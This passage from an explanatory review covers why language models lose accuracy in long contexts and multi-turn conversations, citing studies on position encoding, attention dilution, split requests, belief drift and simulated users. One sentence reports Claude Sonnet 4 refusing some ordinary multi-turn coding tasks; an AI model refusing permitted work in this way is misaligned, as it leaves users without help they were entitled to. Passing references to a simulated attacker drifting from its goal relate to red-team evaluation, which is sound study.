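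In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model beyond its window of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity on books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. To find out why, they fitted curves of the form a(m − n) to random scores between about −1 and 1. The curves stayed small over the first 2,048 distances and then rose above 8,000. Each curve is a sum of 64 waves, which can fit almost any scores inside the training range, but training does not limit its values outside that range.

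Chen and colleagues point out that a model gets a question at position 3,000 wrong even if the answer is nearby, at position 2,900. The model saw distances of 100 tokens in training, but not the 2,900 tokens that separate the question from a token near the start of the document. If that token gets an enormous score, it takes almost all of the attention.

### Rescaling the positions

Position interpolation, Chen and colleagues' remedy, multiplies every position by the old window length divided by the new one. To extend LLaMA from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, it divides positions by 4, so token 6,000 gets the rotations of position 1,500. Fractional positions work because the rotation angles vary continuously. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens dropped from over 1,000 to 16.1 with no further training, and to 6.95 after 1,000 training steps. Without rescaling, 10,000 steps of training on longer text only increased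 the distance at which the model could find a hidden number from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

However, this makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, since their angles now differ by a quarter as much. At a 16-fold extension, LLaMA's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1 to 64.7 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order.

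YaRN, a method from Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reduces this cost by slowing only the pairs that need it. For each pair it computes r, the number of turns the pair completes within the original window. With an extension factor of s, the new frequency is

θ′_j = (1 − γ) θ_j/s + γ θ_j

For Llama models, γ is 0 when r is below 1, 1 when r is above 32, and rises linearly in between. In the 4,096-token example, YaRN leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the 18 slowest by the full factor and slows the other 25 partly. It also multiplies all attention scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)², so the softmax puts more weight on the highest scores.

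YaRN reduced performance on short text, though less than position interpolation did. After a 16-fold extension, LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, dropped from 35.7 to 30.0 percent with YaRN and to 25.9 percent, close to guessing, with position interpolation. YaRN also increases the context length a model can handle, but there is still a limit. A Llama 2 model extended to 65,536 tokens had a perplexity of 2.42 at that length and more than 10 at twice that length.

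Low perplexity doesn't show that a model is using the extra context. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared YaRN, without fine-tuning, with cutting the input down to the original window. Perplexity stayed low in both cases, but neither model could retrieve information from far back. They argue that rescaling makes this failure inevitable. To keep the slow pairs in range, any rescaling has to slow them by at least a factor of s, but models use those pairs mostly to match content, so rescaling changes which distant tokens get attention.

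Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from YaRN in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained models with 345 million parameters on 8,192-token contexts and tested whether the models could find one fact among several similar ones. At 16,384 tokens, applying YaRN without retraining raised an ordinary RoPE model's score from 0 to 93 percent. Gelberg and colleagues got 0.5 percent on a similar test, also at twice the training length. The training data probably explain much of this difference, because Hu and colleagues had turned 5 percent of theirs into retrieval exercises. Their model's score still fell to 39 percent at 131,072 tokens.

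### Removing or retraining position information

Gelberg and colleagues propose removing RoPE after pretraining, then briefly retraining the model at its original length. The model can still work out word order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. RoPE is useful during pretraining because models trained without it have higher perplexity throughout. At twice the training length, their half-billion-parameter model picked the right fact out of several 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for a model that never had RoPE and 19.4 percent for the best rescaling method. Llama 2 7B also did better on long documents with RoPE removed, averaging a score of 26.1 compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

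However, a model without explicit positions can still become dependent on the positions in its training data. Hu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read a token's position from the internal activity of such a model. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the probes became more accurate. Meanwhile, the model's retrieval score rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at the training length but fell from 42 to 1 percent at 131,072 tokens.

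Other researchers keep rotations but change how the model learns them:

- *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) assigns randomly chosen positions during training, so that the model learns from the whole range it will need later.
- Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, reuses a fixed set of angles, so new positions never produce new angles. Perplexity stayed nearly flat up to about 16,000 tokens.
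- *LeRoPE* (2026) lets the model learn its own frequencies. Past the training length it degraded faster than ordinary RoPE, but it did best of all the methods tested when combined with YaRN.
- *Beyond Real* (2025) changes the attention formula so that a pair goes through its whole range of values in half a turn. The slowest pair in the example above would still need about 27,000 tokens.

### Attention among more tokens

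Even with perfect position encoding, a longer context makes it harder for one token to stand out. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is higher than that of each of the other n − 1 tokens by Δ. The softmax gives it the weight

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

For Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981. Among 4,096 tokens the relevant one gets 2,981/(2,981 + 4,095), or about 0.42 of the attention. Among 131,072 tokens it gets about 0.02, although nothing about the token or its score has changed. This is attention dilution. Solving for Δ gives

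Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

To keep a weight of 0.42 in the longer context, the advantage would have to grow from 8 to about 11.5. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required advantage grows logarithmically with context length for any fixed number of relevant tokens.

Distractors that resemble the relevant passage cause most of the degradation. In a worked example in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), one similar distractor receives as much attention as 340 dissimilar ones. If a tenth of the distractors are similar, they receive 97 percent of the attention that goes to distractors. A long context full of near matches should therefore be much harder than an equally long one about unrelated subjects.

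Hu and colleagues separated dilution from the position problem with a scheme called HoPE, which rotates only the faster pairs and so produces no unfamiliar angles. With ordinary attention, their HoPE model retrieved a single fact 99 percent of the time at 16,384 tokens, 75 percent at 32,768 and 1 percent at 65,536. Attention also became much less concentrated as the context grew. Its average entropy was about that of an even split among 85 tokens at a context length of 8,192, and among nearly 1,200 tokens at 65,536.

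They then multiplied each query beyond position 8,192 by 1 + 0.1 ln(position/8,192), which sharpens the softmax without changing the rotations. At 65,536 tokens, retrieval accuracy rose from 1 to 100 percent with no retraining, and from 0 to 83 percent when the context contained several similar facts. This is strong evidence that dilution caused most of the retrieval failures. The multiplication helped much less on a task that required following a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy at that length rose from 0 to 21 percent. The same model had scored 54 percent at its training length.

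A single multiplier may not suit the whole model. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different amounts of sharpening.

Sparse attention limits dilution by letting each query use only a few blocks of text, so the model has to pick the right ones. Two sparse designs in Hu and colleagues' comparison kept attention about equally concentrated as the context grew, but at 65,536 tokens, one ranked the block with the needed fact first in 98 percent of cases and the other in 10 percent. The better design, combined with HoPE, found single facts 99 percent of the time at 512,000 tokens, more than 60 times its training length.

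### Why the usable context can be shorter than the advertised one

Even when a model trains on long windows, it sees fewer pairs of distant tokens than of nearby ones, because a document of L tokens contains only L − k pairs that are k positions apart. If every training document filled a window of 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the pairs would be more than half a window apart and only 1 percent would be more than nine-tenths of a window apart. Most documents are far shorter, and a 4,000-token article contains no distances above 4,000. Developers can pack several documents into one window, but an unrelated document rarely helps to predict the next word, so the model still gets little practice at using distant text.

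Fine-tuning can also leave most of the context unused. *FocuSFT* (2026) measured where a model's attention went as it processed the responses in a 4,096-token transcript. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5 percent went to the content of the context, and much of the rest went to the opening tokens, which often absorb attention when nothing else is relevant. A training method designed to counter this dilution of attention raised the content's share to 41.4 percent.

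How much of an advertised context window is usable depends on the task and on how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Hu and colleagues, for example, count a length as usable if the model keeps at least 80 percent of the score it gets at the training length.

### Tests that hold the task fixed

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models could usually solve and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between each problem's evidence and its question. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word.

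With 30,000 tokens of essays in the middle of its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 percent. The model's advertised context window is about four times as long as those essays. Much of the loss in these experiments came within the first 7,500 tokens. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker could have written that much by turn 15, so length alone may have made it less reliable.

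Replacing the essays with spaces usually reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Du and colleagues then masked the inserted tokens so the model couldn't attend to them. Llama's accuracy still fell from 97 to 47 percent on the additions and from 57.3 to 7.3 percent on programming. Dilution can't explain these drops, because masked tokens don't compete for attention. The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues link the loss to the uneven distribution of positions in training data.

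Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral 7B when the spaces came before the evidence, leaving the evidence next to the question. The distance between the two therefore isn't the whole explanation either. These tests show that a model can find everything it needs in a long context and still get the answer wrong, but they can't cleanly isolate a single cause, because 30,000 spaces in a row are themselves out of distribution, and so is a masked gap of that size.

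Larger commercial models' scores mostly fell less in the version with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower in school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 scored 6.2 points higher. The Claude results are hard to interpret because the paper lists identical figures for two tasks, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from that recitation without the long text. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent on school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays. The remedy works only if the model can find the evidence.

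### Current frontier models

In early 2026, models with the same advertised context window performed very differently on long inputs. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared them on a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a long conversation. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens.

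Six months later, this kind of retrieval was nearly solved. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent.

Scores on tasks that require more than retrieval still fall with length. In GraphWalks, the context is filled with a description of a network, and the model has to trace connections through it. According to Agentpedia, which summarises Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Some of this drop may occur because a longer context presumably describes a bigger network, which makes the problem harder. On an easier version, where the model only has to find direct connections into a node, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.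 These tests don't settle whether frontier models still have the weakness that Du and colleagues found, because that would require lengthening the context without changing the problem.

Developers also try to keep less in the context. OpenAI's programming tool Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when the window fills up and search the earlier text, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why a fix failed. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its work on long tasks by using its own notes.

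### When added text breaks one part of a task

Even a few hundred extra tokens can cause errors if they come in the wrong place. Serval tested this in October 2026 with the ledger task in which Qwen3-8B numbers each line. Each message contains a new record with a short code and two whole numbers. The model must write the next counter value, copy the code and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code has already appeared. Scoring these parts separately shows which one fails.

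Without added text, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. The chance of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to about 1.1 percent afterwards. The model missed repeats of codes from 150 or more steps earlier and increasingly reported new codes as duplicates. Serval then placed a block of text before every record.

| Block before each record | Counter | Duplicate recognition | Copying and adding |
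|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | Failed in all 20 runs | No clear change | No clear change |
| List of codes already seen | Failed in all 20 runs | About three-quarters fewer errors | No clear change |
| The task's rules, repeated | Failed in 6 of 8 runs | Failed within 25 steps in all 8 runs | Similar error rate |
| Invented codes, laid out like the list of seen codes | Failed in 19 of 20 shorter runs | False alarms stayed rare | No clear change |

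The list of seen codes is the most instructive case because it helped with the part of the task it was meant for but broke another, which counting only correct lines would have hidden. The irrelevant prose caused no clear change in copying and adding errors, but it may still do moderate harm, since the data can't rule out an increase of about 60 percent.

Total length can't be the main reason for the counter failures. At step 100, the irrelevant prose lengthened the prompt by about 14 percent and the list of seen codes lengthened it by only 7 percent, but the counter typically failed at step 114 with the prose and at step 18 with the list. The largest prompt in these experiments also filled only about 60 percent of the context window. One possible cause is the layout. Serval added each block to the current message but left it out of the history, so the newest message never looked like the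 earlier ones. Serval's follow-up with invented codes couldn't confirm this explanation.

Restating the true count after every passage of irrelevant prose kept the counter from failing. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the prose alone and in none with the reminder. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder didn't help, and the counter failed in 19 runs. A single reminder right after the first error was much less reliable. In 5 of the 15 runs that received it, the counter never returned to the right value.

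## Models trained on single requests in long conversations

People often begin a conversation with a vague request and fill in the details as they go, but developers mostly test language models on requests that are complete in one message. If most training conversations are also like that, a request that emerges over several turns is out of distribution, even when the conversation is short. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured the drop in performance by giving models the same tasks both in one message and spread over several turns.

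### Splitting one request over several turns

The researchers split requests from existing tests into pieces, which they call shards. In one school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

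GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It had the full list of shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation so far. The researchers didn't tell the tested model that more information was coming. Whenever that model gave a complete answer, a program scored it, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. On tasks with a single right answer, models could therefore try several times in the split version but only once with the complete request.

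In one control condition, the model got the original request. In the other, it got all the shards at once as a bulleted list, to check whether splitting the request had lost information or made the wording harder to follow. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Original request | Shards in one list | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
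| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Write commands for a software tool | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve a school mathematics problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise about 20 documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The full experiment covered 15 models and 600 requests, with ten runs of each, for more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39 percent lower in relative terms (a drop from 90 to 55, for example) when the request came in pieces. When the pieces were given all at once in a bulleted list, models kept 95.1 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as large a share as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment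 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when a ten-sentence document arrived two sentences at a time and 35.9 when it got the whole document at once. New sentences add to a translation without changing the part already done, whereas one new fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

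### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and Hayashi used the ten runs of each request to divide the loss into two parts. They define a model's aptitude, A, and its unreliability, U, as

A = P₉₀

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good runs and bad ones. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. In the split conversations, good and bad runs of the same request differed by about 50 points.

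These definitions make the loss of ability look small. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when the request is complete, but in only two when it is split. The 90th percentile is 100 in both cases, so aptitude is unchanged and the whole decline counts as unreliability. The result still shows that a model that fails in one conversation can often succeed in another with the same information.

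Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this unreliability. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but it stayed at around 30 in split conversations. Even at zero, commercial models can give different replies to the same input, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and Hayashi suspect that models answer too early and then stick to their first answer. In the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from complete requests, possibly because the models patched old drafts instead of rewriting them. This evidence is only correlational, since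 models may answer early more often on problems that are harder for them.

### Editing the model's side of the conversation

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested whether the earlier replies cause the damage by changing only those replies. They used the same six tasks and a mostly newer set of models. They first measured how much each model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell when requests were split. The drop was 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Luna had the smallest drop, although Grok scored highest on complete requests.

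GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. Laban and Hayashi measured its gap at about 0.28, while Li and colleagues measured 0.193, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the set-up. Li and colleagues used a temperature of zero and scored only the final reply.

A follow-up experiment kept the user's messages from the finished conversations but replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The model then wrote its last reply again from this edited history. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, closing only about a seventh of the average gap between scores on complete and split requests.

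That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on the software-command task and fell by 0.133 on programming, probably because the deleted drafts contained useful code. DeepSeek did worse overall, by 0.149. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the edit turned 51 percent of the failed conversations into successes and 15 percent of the successful ones into failures.

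The edit also shortened the history, but this didn't cause the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The improvement was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference, and about 11 percent made the result worse. The original replies that did harm weren't concentrated near the end, so a rule such as deleting the most recent answer wouldn't reliably remove them.

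Some of these rescues would have happened anyway, because rerunning a failed conversation sometimes works by chance. In a check on 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations, replacing a single reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unedited. Blanking all the earlier replies raised it by 0.358 more than regenerating the final answer from the original history. The model's own replies therefore cause some of the failures, at least in conversations chosen because they failed.

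### Length, related turns and harder questions

Splitting a request across several messages spreads out the information and also makes the context longer. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects using programming tasks that take three messages. In a control condition, it replaced the first two messages with requests from unrelated tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and secure code 56.8 percent of the time from a single message, 58 percent after unrelated turns and 38.7 percent after related turns that built up the program step by step. The unrelated conversations were about twice as long as the related ones but averaged only 566 tokens, so the comparison doesn't test the much longer contexts in which Du and colleagues found losses.

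Success rates also depended on the kind of conversation. Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 51.9 percent of the single-message tasks. Its success rate fell to 47.7 percent when the first message contained the main specifications and later ones asked for tidier code, and to 30.8 percent when later messages added new functions. Part of the larger drop could come from the scoring, which joined the code from all three turns before testing it. Some models were also more cautious in conversations. No model refused a single-message task, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7 percent of the time when the user revised or extended the request over several turns.

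Length does more harm in bigger projects. In Wu, Xue and colleagues' *FRONTALK* (2026), a simulated user asks for a website and then requests changes over ten turns, and the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 76.1 percent of the checks when it got all the instructions at once and 42 percent when they came turn by turn. Lowering the limit on each output from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 kept the history shorter and raised the turn-by-turn score to 47.8 percent, recovering about a sixth of the loss. The true effect of length may be larger, because the lower limit also cut off 88 percent of the outputs, which probably lowered the score.

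Other models did better over many turns than with a single request. Across all 100 conversations, GPT-4o passed 56 percent of the checks when the requests came over several turns and 51.4 percent when they came all at once. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 75 and 57.2 percent. Each message described its change in detail, averaging about 94 words, so a model could work on one feature at a time and had little to guess. When the simulated user gave details only in answer to direct questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 23.9 percent. The limit of ten turns still applied, so some details may never have come up.

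On factual questions, errors in the conversation history seem to matter more than its length. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) tested models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. When Qwen2.5-7B was given more of the history, its answers became wordier, but their factual quality fell only slightly. *KnowMT-Bench* also altered the turn before each of 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked alone. Correct but irrelevant text did the least damage, irrelevant errors did more, and errors about the same subject did the most.

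When Qwen's earlier answers to 100 finance questions were replaced with answers that people had checked against reliable sources, the model did better on the final question than it had with no conversation at all. Removing errors can't be the whole reason, since a question asked on its own has no errors before it either. The checked answers probably contained facts that helped with the final question.

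Corrected histories don't always help. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models on 238 real exchanges between patients and doctors on Reddit. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59 on their third. When they replaced GPT-5's earlier answers with the doctors' own, its score on the third question fell further, to 50. Three of the five models did worse with the doctors' answers, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores fall mostly because later questions are harder. The doctors' answers were also shorter than GPT-5's, averaging 62 words compared with 386, so the replacement may have removed explanations that the model could have built on.

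Comparing error rates after wrong and correct answers can overestimate the effect of earlier errors. In the same data, GPT-5 got the next question wrong 38.6 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3 percent of the time after a correct one. Self-conditioning could produce this gap, but so could a difficult medical case that makes every question in the conversation hard. The split-request experiments avoid this problem because the task is the same in every condition.

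### Changes in stated beliefs

A long conversation can change a model's position on an issue as well as its accuracy. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their view on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. They call the answer a stated belief because it may not match anything stable inside the model. The discussions were debates about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would accept and another would refuse.

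After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 percent. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long texts from the opposing side, Grok 4 shifted on 27.2 percent of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent. When GPT-5 chose its own material through web research, it shifted on only 1.7 percent.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied taking a side. GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6 percent of cases after a debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. Testing only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss some changes in its behavior.

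Changing an answer after hearing a good argument can be reasonable, but it is a problem when the model is supposed to hold a fixed position, as Owiredu-Ashley's attacker was. That attacker had its goal from the start, so early guesses about missing details probably don't explain its drift. A gradual move towards the other side's position is a better explanation, although an opinion on a moral dilemma may be easier to change than an assigned goal.

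### Training mismatch or early guesses

Spreading a task over several messages is often harmless. GPT-4o translated just as well when the text came in pieces, unrelated turns did not affect o4-mini, and two of the models in *FRONTALK* did better turn by turn. These results are evidence against the idea that models do badly because they have had too little practice with conversations, since that should make them less accurate on most tasks that take several turns.

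If early guesses cause the loss, it should appear mainly when later messages change the answer, and this is roughly what happened. But the guesses alone don't explain why a model still fails once it has all the facts. In one of Laban and Hayashi's conditions, the user repeated every shard in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it got the same list without the earlier conversation. A good system might also guess wrong about the snowballs before it knows that they melt, but it would drop the guess afterwards.

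When Li and colleagues blanked out the earlier replies to remove the guesses, about six-sevenths of the average gap remained, even though the user's messages still contained every fact. Models may be bad at combining facts from several messages. The edited conversations were also strange, because the assistant had answered a direct question with "Acknowledged," sometimes several times in a row. A model might continue that pattern instead of solving the task.

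The most plausible explanation combines the two. A model should answer a complete request at once, so training on complete requests would teach it to do that and give it little practice in revising. The early guess then does damage because the model hasn't learned to discard it. Laban and Hayashi cite research in which people asked follow-up questions 15 times as often as language models did, which suggests that guessing is partly a habit that training could change. None of these studies gave people the same split requests, though, so we don't know how much worse a careful person would do with them than with complete requests.

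A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on conversations where new facts overturn earlier answers, then compare the copies' losses. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that reduced the loss through reinforcement learning with a gradually harder curriculum, but give no figures. Nam and colleagues' training with planted errors is related evidence because it helped some models ignore wrong answers in the history. But those models always had the complete question, so they never had to assemble it from pieces.

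Training may also help a model decide when to wait. Xie, Hu and colleagues (*PASK*, 2026) trained a model that follows a stream of text and decides at each step whether to stay silent, help immediately or first look up what it knows about the user. They found that many existing models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both, and that targeted training greatly improved this balance. Their model offers help before anyone asks, so the result may not apply when a user is halfway through a request.

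### Restating the request or starting again

Without retraining, the simplest remedy is to repeat the information. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of their tasks, with these average scores:

| How the model got the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with all earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated once at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
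| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Original request | 93.0 | 86.8 |

Repeating everything once at the end recovered about half of the loss. It worked better than repeating the earlier pieces every time, perhaps because the model still makes early guesses despite the constant reminders. But in an ordinary conversation, the software can't predict which message will be the last.

Rawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reminded models of a security policy. A reminder in the last message raised o4-mini's success rate from 30.6 to 35.5 percent, but a reminder in every message raised it only to 32.3 percent. Some models wrote secure code early on, then broke it when they saw the policy again and tried to improve their work. Even with the best reminder, o4-mini remained well below the 49.4 percent it achieved from a single message with no policy.

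When models build websites, the main problem is that new code overwrites old features. By the end of a conversation, GPT-4o had lost 21.4 percent of the features that had worked. Repeating all the earlier instructions cut this to 6.3 percent and raised the overall score from 56 to 62.3 percent. Wu and colleagues got better results with a program that opens the finished website, tests it against every instruction so far, and has the model rebuild it if anything fails. This cut the losses to 0.4 percent and raised the score to 65.3 percent.

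For factual questions, filtering the conversation history helped more than warning the model about it. Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to rely mainly on its own knowledge, and its factual score didn't improve. When the model first picked out the relevant parts of the conversation, its score rose from 22.1 to 24.1, slightly above the 22.9 it got with no conversation. Giving the smaller Qwen2.5-7B search results at every turn raised its score much more, from 17.7 to 41. Most of that gain came from the extra knowledge, because search also raised its score on single questions from 19.9 to 40.8.

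Laban and Hayashi advise users to collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation when the current one goes wrong. They didn't test this directly, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 in the very similar bulleted-list condition, which suggests that a fresh start would recover nearly all of the loss. They also suggest asking the model to collect the requirements. That saves effort, but the user should check the result, since a model that has confused its own assumptions with the user's requirements may include both. A fresh start also discards any useful work in the old conversation. This matters in programming, where Li and colleagues found that deleting the earlier replies usually made the final answer worse.

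## Holding a role other than the assistant's

Even a short conversation about an ordinary subject can be out of distribution for a model that has to play a role other than the assistant's. If a developer tells a chatbot to play a customer, a patient or a confused student, it has to write the kind of message it has often received as input but has rarely been trained to produce. Many models soon go back to explaining, advising and offering help, which is called role reversion.

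Developers give models such roles because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. They use simulated users to test chatbots, simulated students to help train teachers, and pairs of models to generate conversations that train other models. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker had a similar role, since it had to pursue its own goal instead of serving its partner's.

### Training a model to write the user's part

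Naous and colleagues "flipped" real conversations so that the user's messages became the text to predict. They started from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with users, and had GPT-4o write one general sentence summarizing what each user wanted, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria. A conversation with three user messages became four training examples. In the first, the model saw only the summary and had to predict the opening message. In the next two, it also saw the conversation so far and had to predict the user's next message. In the last, it had to predict a special token that ends the conversation.

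The researchers needed summaries to direct the model to a particular task, but kept them vague because the model mostly repeated detailed ones. The training conversations gave about 1.05 million examples, or only about two user messages per conversation. The researchers used these examples to train two of Meta's base models, the larger of which became UserLM-8b.

The result on WildChat also held on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. When both models were given the summary of the user's goal, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on the user messages, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. The gap was widest on opening messages, where a model has no earlier user messages to imitate.

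The researchers prompted the assistants to make occasional typing errors, keep messages short and spread information over several turns, and chose the wording that gave the lowest perplexity on held-out conversations. These instructions made little difference to the style. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3 percent likelihood of being human, compared with 80 percent for UserLM-8b's and 90 percent for real users'. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

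Two further tests measured whether a simulated user would keep to its role and its goal. In the role test, the other side handed the user's multiple-choice question back to it. In the goal test, the user asked something like who sang a certain song, and the other side suggested exploring unusual instruments instead. The simulated user passed if it stuck to its question. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 conversations that passed each test.

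| Simulated user | Kept the user's role | Kept the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | 77.55 | 54.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 63.25 | 78.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 80.20 | 88.70 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.85 | 70.95 |
| USP-8b, trained on user messages by another team | 98.05 | 97.55 |
| UserLM-1b | 91.30 | 93.55 |
| UserLM-8b | 93.95 | 94.65 |

Larger assistants weren't reliably better at playing the user. In both families, the larger model stayed in the user's role less often, while on the goal test the larger Llama did better and the larger GPT did worse. Naous and colleagues suggest that better assistants make worse users because the training that makes them helpful also makes them easy to divert. This is only a reasonable guess, since the study compared just two pairs of models and the two Llama models came from different generations.

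The role test also used a crude scoring rule, which failed any reply containing one or two of the answer choices. A real user who wrote "is it beast?" would fail too, and the researchers didn't measure how often people do that. Still, the difference between 39 and 94 percent is too large to attribute to the rule. The failures also came in the simulated user's second message, so they don't require a long conversation.

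Starting from a base model improved the style of the messages but didn't help the model keep the user's role. When the researchers started from the assistant version of the same 8-billion-parameter model, its messages looked less human (57 percent by Pangram's measure instead of 80) and it was worse at ending conversations. But it kept the user's role in 95.45 percent of cases and the goal in 97.75 percent, both slightly better than UserLM-8b. Training a model to write user messages seems to be enough to stop it from immediately reverting to the assistant's role, even if it was already trained as an assistant.

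### Why a realistic user lowers the assistant's score

Naous and colleagues had their simulated users ask GPT-4o to solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o solved 74.6 percent when another copy played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. An overly cooperative simulated user can make an assistant look more capable than it is, and the quality of a simulated attacker similarly affects safety scores.

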